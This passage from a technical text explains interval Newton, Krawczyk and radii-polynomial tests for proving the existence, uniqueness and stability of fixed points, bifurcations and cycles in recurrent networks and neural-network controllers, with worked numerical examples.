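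For the scalar equation x = tanh(1.5x) on X = [0.8, 0.9], the midpoint residual is G(0.85) ≈ −0.00515 and the slope of G lies between 0.542 and 0.646. This gives N(X) ≈ [0.8579, 0.8595], which lies inside X, so X contains exactly one fixed point. Applying the operator again, to [0.8579, 0.8595], gives an interval about 4 × 10⁻⁷ wide. On [0.2, 0.4], the residual evaluates to [−0.3371, 0.1087], which contains zero and so does not rule out a fixed point. But N([0.2, 0.4]) ≈ [−1.52, −0.026] does not intersect [0.2, 0.4], so there is none. On [0.2, 0.5], the operator is undefined because the slope is zero at 0.439.

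The formula evaluates G at one point, m, and uses the interval only for the slope, which avoids the growth that ruined the naive interval iteration for the square root of 2. Starting from [1, 2], Rump enclosed the root to 13 decimal places in four steps. The program must still evaluate G(m) with intervals, because rounding error in G(m) would otherwise shift N(X).

Nickel (1971), in *On the Newton Method in Interval Analysis*, credits Moore with first suggesting the interval Newton method, but Rump finds it earlier, in a handwritten master's thesis that Teruo Sunaga submitted in Tokyo in 1956. Nickel notes that in one dimension the method always converges if the starting interval contains the zero and the slope enclosure excludes 0. Ordinary Newton iteration has no such guarantee, and Nickel constructs an increasing function for which it alternates forever between x and −x for some starting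 points and diverges for others.

### Several units

With n units, the mean value theorem applies to each coordinate of G separately, and each coordinate has its own intermediate point. Let A be the matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of Gᵢ at the i-th of these points. Then

G(x*) − G(m) = A(x* − m).

The interval Jacobian G'(X) is a matrix of intervals that bound the partial derivatives of G over the whole box X. Each entry of A lies in the corresponding entry of G'(X), though A need not be the Jacobian of G at any single state. The Newton box N(X) is m + V, where V is a box containing the solution v of Av = −G(m) for every matrix A in G'(X).

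The conclusions are the same as for one unit, and Nickel proved them in this setting. *Inclusion methods for systems of nonlinear equations* (Alefeld, 1994) gives a short argument for existence. For each x in X, let A(x) be the average Jacobian along the segment from m to x. The map that takes x to m − A(x)⁻¹G(m) is continuous, and its values lie in N(X). If N(X) lies inside X, Brouwer's theorem gives a state x that this map leaves unchanged. For this state A(x)(x − m) = −G(m), so G(x) = 0. X contains at most one zero, because two distinct zeros x and y would require A(x − y) = 0 for some matrix A in G'(X), and every matrix in G'(X) is invertible.

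V is hard to compute. Kearfott (1998), in *Interval Newton Methods*, notes that finding the narrowest such box is NP-hard in general, so programs compute a wider one. Gaussian elimination with interval entries can fail because it divides by an interval that contains 0, even when G'(X) contains no singular matrix. It can also produce boxes too wide to be useful. In an example by Schwandt that Alefeld reproduces, the equations v² − u² = 1 and v = u² have exactly one solution with u and v between 1.1 and 1.9. With interval elimination, the Newton box contains the entire starting box, so the iteration never shrinks it.

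Preconditioning reduces this problem. The program computes an ordinary matrix Y that approximately inverts the midpoint of G'(X), and multiplies both sides of the system by it. The new interval matrix B = Y G'(X) is close to the identity if X is small. Starting from V = X − m, the program then solves the i-th equation for vᵢ,

vᵢ = −(cᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} Bᵢⱼ vⱼ) / Bᵢᵢ, where c = Y G(m),

intersects the result with the previous interval for vᵢ, and uses the narrower interval in the next row. This is the Gauss-Seidel form of the interval Newton method, also known as the Hansen-Sengupta operator. Here the program must check that the new box lies strictly inside X, without touching its boundary. Because of the intersections, the new box can never extend beyond X, so a check that allows touching would always succeed.

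In *On Solving Systems of Equations Using Interval Arithmetic*, Hansen (1968) also changed a detail of Moore's version to sharpen its bounds. In extreme cases, this change produces convergence where the original fails. Nickel credits Hansen with the idea behind a narrower interval Jacobian. The program moves from m to x one coordinate at a time, so in the j-th column it needs intervals only for coordinates j to n and can use its single value from m for each of the others.

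### The Krawczyk operator

In 1969 Krawczyk found a way to avoid solving an interval system at all, in *Newton-Algorithmen zur Bestimmung von Nullstellen mit Fehlerschranken* (1969). Kearfott (1998), in *Interval Fixed Point Theory*, explains the operator through the map

P(x) = x − Y G(x),

which is Newton's method with a fixed matrix Y in place of the inverse Jacobian. If Y is invertible, P leaves exactly the zeros of G unchanged. Its Jacobian is I − Y G'(x), where I is the identity matrix, and this is small when Y approximately inverts G'(x). Bounding P over X by the mean value theorem gives

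K(X) = m − Y G(m) + (I − Y G'(X))(X − m).

The box K(X) contains P(x) for every x in X. The matrix Y can be computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, without a bound on its error. A poor Y makes K(X) wider and the test more likely to fail, but it cannot make a false result pass.

The conditions for each conclusion are:

- If K(X) lies inside X, possibly touching the boundary, and Y is invertible, then X contains at least one fixed point.
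- If K(X) lies in the interior of X, then X contains exactly one fixed point. Y and every matrix in G'(X) are then automatically invertible.
- If K(X) and X have no point in common, then X contains no fixed point, whatever Y is.

Existence follows from Brouwer's theorem because P maps X into itself, so P(x) = x for some x in X. Then Y G(x) = 0, and since Y is invertible, G(x) = 0. Absence follows because any fixed point x* of the network in X is also a fixed point of P, so x* = P(x*) lies in K(X).

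To prove uniqueness, let m be the midpoint of X, r the vector of its half-widths, and M the matrix of the largest absolute values in each entry of I − Y G'(X). The last term of K(X) is then a box centered at zero with half-widths Mr. If K(X) lies in the interior of X, then Mr < r in every coordinate. When each coordinate is measured in units of its half-width, P therefore brings any two distinct states in X closer together, so it has at most one fixed point there. The same inequality shows that Y A is invertible for every A in G'(X), so Y and A are invertible too. Rump proves a version of this theorem in which m can be any point of the box.

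*Interval Fixed Point Theory* reports a different condition for uniqueness, which Moore gave in 1977. If some norm of I − Y G'(X) is below 1, X contains at most one zero. If K(X) also lies inside X, there is exactly one. According to *Existence of Solutions and Iterations for Nonlinear Equations* (1988), Moore's paper on the operator began the systematic use of Brouwer's theorem with interval arithmetic. *Interval Fixed Point Theory* also cites a theorem by Neumaier for interval Newton methods in general, which says that if the Newton box lies in the interior of X, then X contains exactly one zero.

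Uniqueness needs one of these extra conditions. The earlier ReLU unit, which feeds its own state back with weight 1, shows why. On an interval X of positive states, G and its derivative are both zero, so K(X) = X for every Y. K(X) lies inside X and X contains a fixed point, but that fixed point is not unique because every state in X is one.

Some programs replace derivatives with slopes, which measure only how G changes between m and another point of the box. Slopes give narrower intervals and still prove existence, but they do not prove uniqueness on their own because they don't measure the change between two points that both differ from m. *Interval Fixed Point Theory* describes a two-stage test that proves uniqueness by using derivatives on a small box around the solution and slopes on a larger box around it.

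The Krawczyk operator is convenient, but its boxes are usually wider than those of other interval Newton methods. *An Interval Newton Method* (1983) combines Gauss-Seidel steps, ordinary Newton steps and elimination, and reports finding solutions in as little as a quarter to a third of the time Krawczyk's method took. However, on Schwandt's example, where interval elimination makes no progress, one Krawczyk step with the inverse of the midpoint matrix shrinks the range of u from [1.1, 1.9] to about [1.1, 1.56].

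### The test on the two-unit network

For the network x₁ = tanh(1.5x₂), x₂ = tanh(1.5x₁), let X = [0.8, 0.9]² and m = (0.85, 0.85). Since tanh(1.275) ≈ 0.85515, both coordinates of G(m) are about −0.00515. The diagonal entries of G'(X) are 1, and the off-diagonal entries have the form −1.5(1 − tanh²(1.5x)), which lies between −0.4576 and −0.3540 for x in [0.8, 0.9].

The inverse of the Jacobian at m has diagonal entries of about 1.194 and off-diagonal entries of about 0.481. With these rounded values as the entries of Y, the diagonal entries of I − Y G'(X) lie in [−0.0238, 0.0262] and the off-diagonal entries lie in [−0.0584, 0.0654]. The largest absolute values of the entries in each row sum to less than 0.092.

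Both coordinates of m − Y G(m) are about 0.8586. The last term of K(X) adds at most 0.092 × 0.05 = 0.0046 in either direction, so

K(X) ≈ [0.8540, 0.8633]².

K(X) lies in the interior of X = [0.8, 0.9]², so X contains exactly one fixed point, and that point lies in K(X). The Gauss-Seidel form with the same Y gives the smaller box [0.8552, 0.8623] × [0.8577, 0.8597]. The second interval is narrower because its calculation uses the improved first interval.

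The direct test on F would also have succeeded at (a, a), but at the origin it fails on every square, while the Krawczyk test can succeed. The Jacobian of G at the origin has diagonal entries 1 and off-diagonal entries −1.5, and its exact inverse has diagonal entries −0.8 and off-diagonal entries −1.2. Let X = [−r, r]² and let Y be this inverse. Then G(m) = 0, and the row sums of the largest absolute values in I − Y G'(X) are 3 tanh²(1.5r). For r = 0.4 this is about 0.865, which gives K(X) ≈ [−0.347, 0.347]² and proves that the origin is the only fixed point in [−0.4, 0.4]². The Krawczyk test works for every r below 0.43899. At that size G'(X) includes a singular matrix, so the test fails for every choice of Y.

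### Bounding the derivatives of a layer

For a tanh layer F(x) = tanh(Wx + b), the program first bounds each unit's input, sᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ, over the box X. The derivative of tanh at s is 1 − tanh²(s), which equals 1 at s = 0 and decreases on both sides, so over the interval for sᵢ it is largest at the point nearest 0 and smallest at the endpoint farthest from 0. These two values are the endpoints of an interval Dᵢ, and the entry of G'(X) in row i and column j is −DᵢWᵢⱼ, plus 1 if i = j. The shortcut 1 − xᵢ² can't be used here because it gives the derivative only at a fixed point, and the test requires bounds at every state in the box.

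In a gated network, units called gates multiply other quantities by numbers between 0 and 1. A common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), computes an update gate z, a reset gate r and a candidate state h from the current state x. With coordinatewise products, one form of its update is

F(x) = (1 − z)x + zh, where h = tanh(U(rx) + b).

Both gates use the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), for example r = σ(Rx + d). At a fixed point, z(h − x) = 0, and z is never zero, so x = h. The program can therefore certify zeros of x − h(x) and leave out the update gate.

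Differentiating the input to the i-th tanh with respect to xₖ gives

Uᵢₖrₖ + Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ xⱼ rⱼ(1 − rⱼ) Rⱼₖ.

The gate rⱼ increases with its input, so its values at the two endpoints bound it. The factor rⱼ(1 − rⱼ) is the derivative of σ. Like the derivative of tanh, it is largest at input 0, where it equals 1/4, and decreases on both sides, so the same rule bounds it. Multiplying the whole expression by the interval for the derivative of the i-th tanh gives a bound on ∂hᵢ/∂xₖ.

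For a single unit with h(x) = tanh(3σ(x)x) and X = [0.9, 1], these rules bound the derivative of h between 0.129 and 0.232. At m = 0.95, x − h(x) is about −0.0177, and the interval Newton operator gives about [0.970, 0.974]. This interval lies inside X, so there is exactly one fixed point in X, regardless of the update gate. For large networks, automatic differentiation with intervals applies these rules without hand-derived formulas.

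### Proving stability

The certificate locates a fixed point only to within a box, so a proof of stability must cover the Jacobian J of F at every state in that box. The simplest proof uses the fact that no eigenvalue of J exceeds in magnitude the largest row sum of the absolute values of its entries. For the two-unit network, the nonzero entries of J over K(X) are at most 0.399, so every eigenvalue has magnitude below 0.4 and the fixed point near (0.8586, 0.8586) is attracting.

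For the gated unit above, J at the fixed point is 1 − z(1 − h'), where h' is the derivative of h. This number lies strictly between 0.129 and 1 for any z between 0 and 1, so the fixed point is attracting, and the update gate affects how fast nearby states approach it. In a GRU with n units, J = I − Z(I − H), where Z is the diagonal matrix of update-gate values and H is the Jacobian of h. In larger networks the update gate can also affect stability, so a program must include it at this stage.

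Row sums often give eigenvalue bounds that are too large to be useful. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a row sum of 10.5, although both its eigenvalues are 0.5. A program can often get better bounds by changing coordinates. It computes approximate eigenvectors, makes them the columns of a matrix V, and encloses V⁻¹JV with intervals. The result is nearly diagonal if the eigenvectors are well separated. By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue lies in a disc centered at a diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute off-diagonal entries in that row. A group of k discs that does not touch the others contains exactly k eigenvalues. If no disc touches the unit circle, this proves how many unstable directions the fixed point has in discrete time. For continuous time, the program compares the discs with the vertical line where the real part is 1.

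For the two-unit network, the Krawczyk test on [−0.1, 0.1]² shows that the fixed point at the origin lies within 0.0067 of zero in each coordinate. In the basis (1, 1), (1, −1), one of the discs enclosing the Jacobian's eigenvalues is centered between 1.4998 and 1.5 and the other between −1.5 and −1.4998, both with radii below 0.0001. This proves that the origin repels in both directions in discrete time and is a saddle in continuous time.

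Gershgorin discs can be much larger than necessary when several eigenvalues nearly coincide and have nearly parallel eigenvectors. For such clusters, Rump gives a Krawczyk-like test that encloses the eigenvalues together with their invariant subspace. For a single eigenvalue λ, it amounts to applying Krawczyk's test to Jx = λx with one coordinate of x held fixed. Enclosing one eigenvalue this way can prove that a fixed point is unstable, but proving stability requires bounds on all n eigenvalues.

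### Choosing the box and paying for the test

The test box must be large enough to contain the fixed point but small enough that the Jacobian doesn't vary too much over it. Alefeld proposes running Newton's method in ordinary arithmetic until it has nearly converged, then centering the box on the last iterate and using the largest coordinate change in the last step as its half-width. For example, the two-unit network's Newton step goes from (0.85, 0.85) to about (0.8586, 0.8586), so the box is centered at the new point and extends 0.0086 in each direction. Rump's program instead starts from an enclosure of the Newton correction, widens it by about 10% and tests it. If the test fails, the program widens the new enclosure and tries again, up to 15 times.

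Certified boxes also replace the tolerance that search programs use to merge duplicates. Two candidates approximate the same fixed point if they lie in a box certified to contain exactly one, and different fixed points if their certified boxes do not overlap. Larger certified boxes are especially useful because they rule out other fixed points over more space. Schichl and Neumaier (2004) refined the analysis of the Krawczyk operator with slopes, which significantly enlarged the regions it can exclude around a zero.

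Most of the computing time goes into inverting an n-by-n matrix and multiplying the result by the interval Jacobian. Each step takes on the order of n³ operations, or about a billion multiplications for 1,000 units, before the overhead of interval arithmetic. Rump tested his program on a discretized differential equation with up to 2,000 unknowns. It enclosed every coordinate with a relative error below 10⁻¹⁵, and at the largest size it took about a ninth of the time of Matlab's ordinary solver. Rump warns that this speed advantage is not typical, but the experiment shows that certifying a single solution is feasible at this size.

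The box has to shrink as networks grow, though this rarely matters for a single certificate. Let w be the largest row sum of |Wᵢⱼ| in a tanh network. Let Y be the inverse Jacobian at m, and y the largest row sum of its absolute entries. The derivative of tanh changes at a rate of at most 0.77, so over a box of half-width r the row sums of |I − Y G'(X)| are at most 0.77yw²r. In a 1,000-unit network with random weights of standard deviation 1.5/√1000, w is about 40. If y is 100, this bound is below 1 for r up to about 8 × 10⁻⁶.

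In that network, a candidate with a residual of 10⁻¹⁴ has a Newton step of at most about 10⁻¹² and passes the test easily. But a candidate from a single-precision search that stops at q = 10⁻¹² may have a residual of 10⁻⁶ and a Newton step of up to 10⁻⁴, so it needs a few Newton steps in double precision before the test. The norm-based tests in the next section use bounds of this kind to certify fixed points.

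### Nearly singular Jacobians

The condition for exactly one fixed point also implies that every matrix in G'(X) is invertible, so it fails on any box that contains a degenerate fixed point, even if that is the only fixed point in the box. The abstract of *Existence Verification for Higher Degree Singular Zeros of Nonlinear Systems* by Kearfott and Dian (2003) states that no computational technique can verify existence in the general case when the Jacobian is singular at the solution.

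Degenerate fixed points occur at bifurcations, where fixed points appear, disappear or merge as a weight or input changes. In the false-positive example, F(x) = tanh(1.5x) − c, two positive fixed points merge at x ≈ 0.43899 as c rises to about 0.1383643. At c = 0.13836, the slope of G at each point has magnitude about 0.004, and the interval Newton test can certify each point separately if the interval around it excludes 0.43899. For the larger point, [0.4402, 0.4422] works. As c approaches the critical value, the gap between the points and the slope both shrink roughly in proportion to the square root of the difference between c and that value. In double precision, the test fails when this difference is around 10⁻¹⁶, while the two points are still about 2 × 10⁻⁸ apart.

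Rump's experiments on multiple roots show the same loss of accuracy. He raised a function with a simple root near 0.82 to different powers and enclosed the resulting group of roots, proving only how many roots the enclosure contained, counted with multiplicity. The enclosure's radius was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a simple root, 3 × 10⁻⁷ for a double root and 0.0015 for a fourfold root. The method failed for a fivefold root.

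Another approach is to certify the bifurcation itself. Treat c as an unknown and solve for the point where the residual and its slope are both zero:

x − tanh(1.5x) + c = 0, 1 − 1.5(1 − tanh²(1.5x)) = 0.

The combined system has an invertible Jacobian at its solution, so the Krawczyk test can enclose the critical offset near 0.1383643. This turns the earlier calculation that the unit with offset 0.13837 has no positive fixed point into a proof. For n units, Rump describes a similar system whose 2n unknowns consist of the state, a small change to one equation, and a vector that the Jacobian of G sends to zero.

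Line attractors and ring attractors are harder to certify because their fixed points form a line or a closed loop. If the curve of fixed points is exact, every small box around one fixed point contains infinitely many others, so no correct test can certify that the box contains only one. Trained networks usually only approximate such a curve, and the residual along it can be too small to tell whether the curve contains isolated fixed points or only slow points.

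In the sentiment networks, the slowest mode decays over roughly 1,000 words, so J has an eigenvalue near 0.999 and I − J has one near 0.001. The threshold that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used allows a residual of length 0.0014 in a 200-unit network. If that residual lies along the slow direction, the Newton step has length 1.4, which is more than the distance from 0 to a tanh unit's limit of 1. Such a point must be refined before it can be a candidate for certification, and refinement may show that no fixed point is there.

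An analyst can still prove part of the line-attractor description. Rump's version of the test accepts intervals as parameters and proves that every parameter value in them has exactly one solution. The analyst can treat one coordinate t, which varies along the slow direction, as a parameter and solve only n − 1 of the n equations for the other coordinates. The slow direction then no longer makes the system nearly singular. If the test succeeds for t in an interval, the solutions form a curve with exactly one state for each t, and every fixed point in the box lies on it. Bounding the remaining coordinate of G along the curve gives a proven bound on the network's speed there. If that coordinate has opposite signs at two points of the curve, a fixed point lies between them.

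## Certifying with norm bounds, and what has been proved about networks this way

The Krawczyk test computes a separate interval for every coordinate of the state. A related test summarizes the same information in three numbers and checks one inequality between them. Mathematicians developed it mainly for differential equations, and the computer-assisted proofs about neural networks described below use it.

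### Three bounds and one inequality

The starting point is again Newton's method with a fixed matrix,

P(x) = x − A G(x),

where A approximately inverts the Jacobian of G at the candidate m. (This is the matrix written Y in the Krawczyk operator. The literature on norm bounds uses Y for a number.) The size ‖x‖ of a state is its largest absolute coordinate, and the size of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. The analyst chooses a radius r* and computes three upper bounds:

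- Y bounds ‖A G(m)‖, the length of the Newton step from m.
- Z₀ bounds ‖I − A G'(m)‖, the error of the approximate inverse.
- Z₂ bounds ‖A (G'(x) − G'(m))‖ for every x within r* of m, the variation of the Jacobian.

Let q = Z₀ + Z₂ (in this section, q does not denote the speed). If q < 1 and Y/(1 − q) ≤ r*, then G has exactly one zero within r* of m, and its distance from m is at most Y/(1 − q).

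The proof starts by writing the Jacobian of P as (I − A G'(m)) − A (G'(x) − G'(m)). Its size is at most q throughout the ball of radius r*, so P multiplies the distance between any two states in the ball by at most q. P moves m by at most Y. It therefore sends any state within r of m to a state within Y + qr of m, and Y + qr is at most r when r ≥ Y/(1 − q). P then maps the ball of radius r into itself and contracts it, so by Banach's contraction theorem it leaves exactly one state in the ball unchanged. Since Z₀ < 1, A is invertible, so this state is a zero of G. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, Banach's also holds in infinite-dimensional spaces, which is why the method suits differential equations.

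For the two-unit network, take m = (0.85, 0.85), r* = 0.05 and the same approximate inverse A as before, with entries 1.194 and 0.481. The Newton step has length 0.0086, and rounding in A gives Z₀ ≈ 0.0004. Within the ball, the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian differ from their values at m by at most 0.0545, and each row of A sums to 1.675, so Z₂ ≈ 0.0913. The contraction factor Z₀ + Z₂ is about 0.092, so the radius is 0.0086/(1 − 0.092) ≈ 0.0095. This agrees with the Krawczyk test on the same square, whose one fixed point lies within 0.0095 of (0.85, 0.85).

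We can locate the fixed point more precisely. P maps m to the Newton point (0.8586, 0.8586) and maps the fixed point to itself, so the fixed point lies within 0.092 × 0.0095 ≈ 0.0009 of the Newton point.

### One number or one interval per coordinate

On a cube of half-width r centered at m, the Krawczyk test requires that, in each coordinate, the Newton step plus r times the row sum be less than r. The norm test combines the largest step with the largest row sum, even if they belong to different coordinates, so it can fail where the Krawczyk test passes. Suppose r = 0.1, the two steps are 0.08 and 0.001, and the row sums are 0.1 and 0.95. The Krawczyk test passes, because 0.08 + 0.01 and 0.001 + 0.095 are both below 0.1. The norm test fails, because 0.08 + 0.095 is 0.175. Measuring each coordinate in its own units avoids some of these failures.

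What the norm test offers in return is a formula that an analyst can solve for every radius at once. Suppose that the Jacobian of G changes at a rate of at most κ, so that ‖G'(x) − G'(m)‖ ≤ κr within distance r of m. Then Z₂ is at most ‖A‖κr, and the test succeeds for every r with

p(r) = ‖A‖κ r² − (1 − Z₀) r + Y < 0.

The function p is called the radii polynomial. In the two-unit network κ is √3, so p(r) ≈ 2.90r² − 0.9996r + 0.0086, which is negative for r between about 0.0089 and 0.335. The network therefore has a fixed point within 0.0089 of (0.85, 0.85) and no other within 0.335.

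The classical Newton-Kantorovich theorem uses the exact inverse and averages the Jacobian along the segment from m to x, which halves the quadratic term. Its condition is 2‖A‖κY ≤ 1, while the radii polynomial with Z₀ = 0 requires 4‖A‖κY < 1. The left sides here are about 0.05 and 0.10, so both hold easily.

The polynomial also gives numerical searches a threshold with a proof behind it. Since Y is at most ‖A‖ times the residual, a fixed point certainly exists near m if

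‖G(m)‖ < 1/(4κ‖A‖²),

again neglecting Z₀. In the earlier example of a 1,000-unit random network with row sums of about 40 and ‖A‖ = 100, κ is about 1,230 and the residual must be below 2 × 10⁻⁸. A speed below 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ is enough to guarantee this. No single threshold works for all networks, because the requirement tightens with the square of ‖A‖. In the sentiment networks, where the slowest mode lasts about 1,000 words, ‖A‖ is at least about 1,000 and the residual must be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷/κ. At the false positive near 0.439 the condition fails at every nearby state, as it must.

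Like the Krawczyk test, all of these certificates are local, so they cannot show that a search found every fixed point. Even with the larger radii from the polynomial (0.335 around ±(0.85, 0.85) and 0.289 around the origin), the three certified squares of the two-unit network cover only about a fifth of [−1, 1]².

### Hopf bifurcations in networks of up to 400 units

Kuehn and Queirolo (2022), in *Computer Validation of Neural Network Dynamics*, applied the radii polynomial to recurrent networks with 2 to 400 units and proved that Hopf bifurcations exist. At a Hopf bifurcation, an equilibrium gains or loses two unstable directions as a parameter changes, and a cycle appears.

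Their main example is the antisymmetric recurrent network. Without outside input, its update is

x → x + ε tanh(Ŵx + b), where Ŵ = W − Wᵀ + γI

and ε is a small step size. The matrix W − Wᵀ is antisymmetric, so all its eigenvalues lie on the imaginary axis, and γ shifts them all by the same real amount. For small ε the update is one step of Euler's method for the differential equation dx/dt = tanh(Ŵx + b). The proofs are about this differential equation.

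The network's equilibria are the solutions of the linear system Ŵx + b = 0, because the hyperbolic tangent is zero only at zero, so finding them takes no search. Kuehn and Queirolo set b = 0, which makes x = 0 an equilibrium for every γ. Since the existence of this equilibrium is immediate, their proof is about the bifurcation.

The Jacobian at 0 is Ŵ. As γ rises through 0, all its eigenvalues cross the imaginary axis at once, which is very degenerate. A matrix computed from data would probably not be exactly antisymmetric, so Kuehn and Queirolo added a small random matrix to Ŵ. The pairs of eigenvalues then cross at different values of γ, and each crossing can be a separate Hopf bifurcation.

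To certify a crossing, they turned it into a zero of a larger system. Write the right-hand side of the differential equation as f(x, γ) and its Jacobian with respect to x as J. At the crossing, J has an eigenvalue iλ on the imaginary axis, with a complex eigenvector v + iw. Separating the real and imaginary parts of J(v + iw) = iλ(v + iw) gives

Jv + λw = 0, Jw − λv = 0.

These equations are solved together with f(x, γ) = 0. Any complex multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector, which would leave infinitely many solutions, so two more equations, φᵀv = 0 and φᵀw = 1, fix the multiple for a chosen vector φ. The unknowns are x, v, w, γ and λ, which makes 3n + 2 equations in 3n + 2 unknowns, or 1,202 for 400 units. Newton's method finds an approximate solution, and the radii polynomial proves that a true one lies nearby. Kuehn and Queirolo measured distances with the Euclidean norm and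 bounded the variation of the Jacobian through second derivatives over a box. They did the arithmetic in Intlab, Rump's interval library for Matlab, so the bounds account for rounding.

In the 400-unit case they found 200 bifurcations numerically, one for each pair of eigenvalues, and validated 198. They note that the test fails in the rare cases where Ŵ is singular at the bifurcation. A line of states then solves Ŵx = 0, so the equilibrium at 0 is not isolated.

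A cycle is guaranteed to appear only if the bifurcation is nondegenerate. No other eigenvalue may lie on the imaginary axis, the pair must cross it at nonzero speed, and the first Lyapunov coefficient must not be zero. Kuehn and Queirolo treat the last two conditions as equivalent, although the standard theorem lists them separately. This error is harmless because a successful radii polynomial test already proves that the speed is nonzero. If the speed were zero, a small change in γ, together with the matching change in the eigenvector, would satisfy the augmented equations to first order. Their Jacobian would then be singular and the test would fail. Kuehn and Queirolo report that most of the nondegeneracy checks succeeded. The Lyapunov coefficient was positive in every validated run, so the cycles are unstable.

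Computer-assisted proofs validated ten bifurcations in a 20-unit network. MatCont, a standard program for following equilibria and cycles numerically, found only nine, mainly because some were very close together, but it also identified the validated ones when given suitable starting points. Further proofs validated bifurcations in six-unit systems with other structures, including one with three layers. The diagrams that follow the cycles away from the bifurcations were computed numerically, without proof.

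All of these weights were random, not trained. The example is also unusually easy in one respect, because the second derivative of tanh is zero at 0, so the nonlinearity makes the Jacobian vary very little near this equilibrium. A trained network with a fixed point at partly saturated states would be a harder case. The results still show that the test can handle more than a thousand unknowns when the candidate is accurate.

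The proved values of γ also do not apply exactly to the discrete network. An eigenvalue iλ of the differential equation becomes the eigenvalue 1 + iελ of the update. Its magnitude is already above 1, so the discrete network bifurcates at a slightly lower γ.

### Cycles under trained controllers

Norm bounds can also certify a cycle. If g is the update map, a cycle of m steps consists of states x₁, …, xₘ with x₂ = g(x₁), x₃ = g(x₂) and so on, until x₁ = g(xₘ). These equations form a system with m times as many unknowns as g has variables. The cycles are the zeros of this system, and the test applies to it unchanged.

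Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, applied this approach to trained controllers for two simulated machines, a pendulum and a pole attached to a moving cart. In each case, the controller must swing the pendulum or pole up and hold it upright. The controllers are feedforward networks, which compute an action from the machine's current state and keep no memory. The recurrence comes from the closed loop, in which the action changes the state and the new state determines the next action. The update map therefore has only two variables for the pendulum (angle and angular velocity) and four for the cart and pole, however large the network is.

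Cyranka and colleagues trained the original networks by reinforcement learning. They also fitted short formulas and small networks, with 10 units for the pendulum and 25 for the cart-pole, to imitate the originals, then tuned these substitutes for performance. The pendulum cycles they proved belong to formulas rather than to the trained network, for which their search found no stable cycle. One formula came from earlier work by Landajuela and colleagues. Its average return over 100 episodes was −150 with the simulator's usual integration scheme but −703 with the explicit Euler scheme at the same step size. Under the explicit scheme, Cyranka and colleagues proved that the pendulum can keep rotating forever, with one full turn every 28 steps. At smaller step sizes, the proved cycles have up to 1,870 steps, or about 3,740 unknowns.

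The cart-pole result concerns a trained network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. It establishes that four cycles exist, each 69 to 141 steps long, using systems of roughly 280 to 570 unknowns. The paper presents this as the first known proof of a periodic orbit for a deep network controller. In these cycles the pole never leans more than 0.062 radians (about 3.5 degrees), so the controller keeps it nearly upright but never completely still.

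A continuous oscillation rarely takes a whole number of simulation steps, so a cycle may not close exactly at a given step size. When the proof failed for a fixed step size, it was repeated with the step size as an unknown and one added equation. The cart-pole theorem therefore holds for steps of 0.009808 and 0.009821, not for the 0.01 used in training. For the other two cycles, the paper's table lists steps near 0.0005, but the theorem gives a value near 0.005. The theorem's value fits better, because 141 steps of 0.004972 take 0.70 seconds, close to the 0.73 seconds of the 74-step cycle.

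The second problem is that rectified linear units and limits on the controller's output have corners where no derivative exists. Cyranka and colleagues wrote the simulator to stop with an error if an interval contains such a corner, so a completed calculation also proves that the map is smooth on the whole ball. They usually started with a radius of 10⁻⁴ and reduced it if necessary.

Treating a cycle as one large system also keeps the intervals narrow, because each equation contains only one step of the simulation. By contrast, using intervals to simulate one pendulum trajectory forward for 1,000 steps required numbers with at least 163 bits. For the trained cart-pole network, forward simulation gave no useful bounds on the long, badly controlled trajectories the search had found, so those remain numerical observations.

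The paper describes the proved cycles as stable, but the theorem proves only that they exist and are locally unique. The search finds cycles by simulation, which favors stable ones, but the Newton correction that follows can converge to an unstable one. One of the paper's figures shows a trajectory that stays near an unstable cycle before it settles.

### Networks whose output is a fixed point

A deep equilibrium network solves x = φ(Wx + Uu + c) for a given input u, where φ is an activation function such as tanh, and computes its output from the solution x. Certifying a fixed point therefore certifies an intermediate result of the network's computation. If the equation has several solutions, the output also depends on which one the solver reaches.

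*Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (Borisevich, preprint, September 2026) proposes certificates for this problem. The easiest case is a network whose update map contracts all distances by a factor k < 1. Such a network has exactly one fixed point, and any computed state with residual r lies within r/(1 − k) of it.

For other networks, Borisevich follows one solution while the input changes gradually from a starting value to the desired one. The theorem assumes a known solution at the start, a bounded region with no solutions on its boundary, and bounds on the inverse Jacobian and on the effect of the input at every solution inside. Under these assumptions, exactly one continuous path of solutions leads from the starting solution to the final input. With further bounds on second derivatives in a tube around the path, a tracking algorithm computes the end point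 to b binary digits. The computation required grows polynomially with b and the length of the network's description, provided that the bounds and the computation for each evaluation do too. An analyst must prove the bounds for each network, and Borisevich states that there may be other equilibria not connected to the path.

The paper's local test is a stricter version of the norm test. It requires a contraction factor of at most 1/4 and a Newton step of at most r/8. In the two-unit network, starting from (0.85, 0.85), the test fails for r = 0.05 because the step of 0.0086 is too long, but it succeeds for r = 0.07. With the paper's more conservative constant for tanh (2 instead of 0.77), the test fails for every radius until the analyst takes another Newton step. The stricter limits allow for a small change in the input, so one calculation can certify a short piece of the path instead of a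 single point.

The method can also pass a fold, where two fixed points merge as in the false-positive example. It treats the input as another unknown and measures progress along the curve of solutions. The paper's example is the single unit

x = tanh(2x + u),

whose curve of solutions has folds at x = ±1/√2. At each fold, the slope of the residual in x is zero, but the matrix for the extended system has an inverse of norm 2.

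As designed, the tests are rigorous against rounding because they use exact fractions and proven error bounds for tanh. The proof assistant Lean 4 has checked the local certificates and the finite tracking procedure, but not the search that generates the certificates or the theorem that joins them into a complete path. The numerical experiments ran in ordinary double precision without certified bounds. The experiment on trained equilibrium networks used seven hidden units, five random seeds and the small task of distinguishing the digits 3 and 8, and it tested for an equilibrium only by recording whether the solver had converged. The fully worked-out solver with a proven error covers one unit with chosen weights, x = tanh(−2x + u). This equation has a single solution for each input, and averaging the old and new states halves the error at every step. The preprint therefore gives a method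 for certifying trained equilibrium networks but does not certify one.

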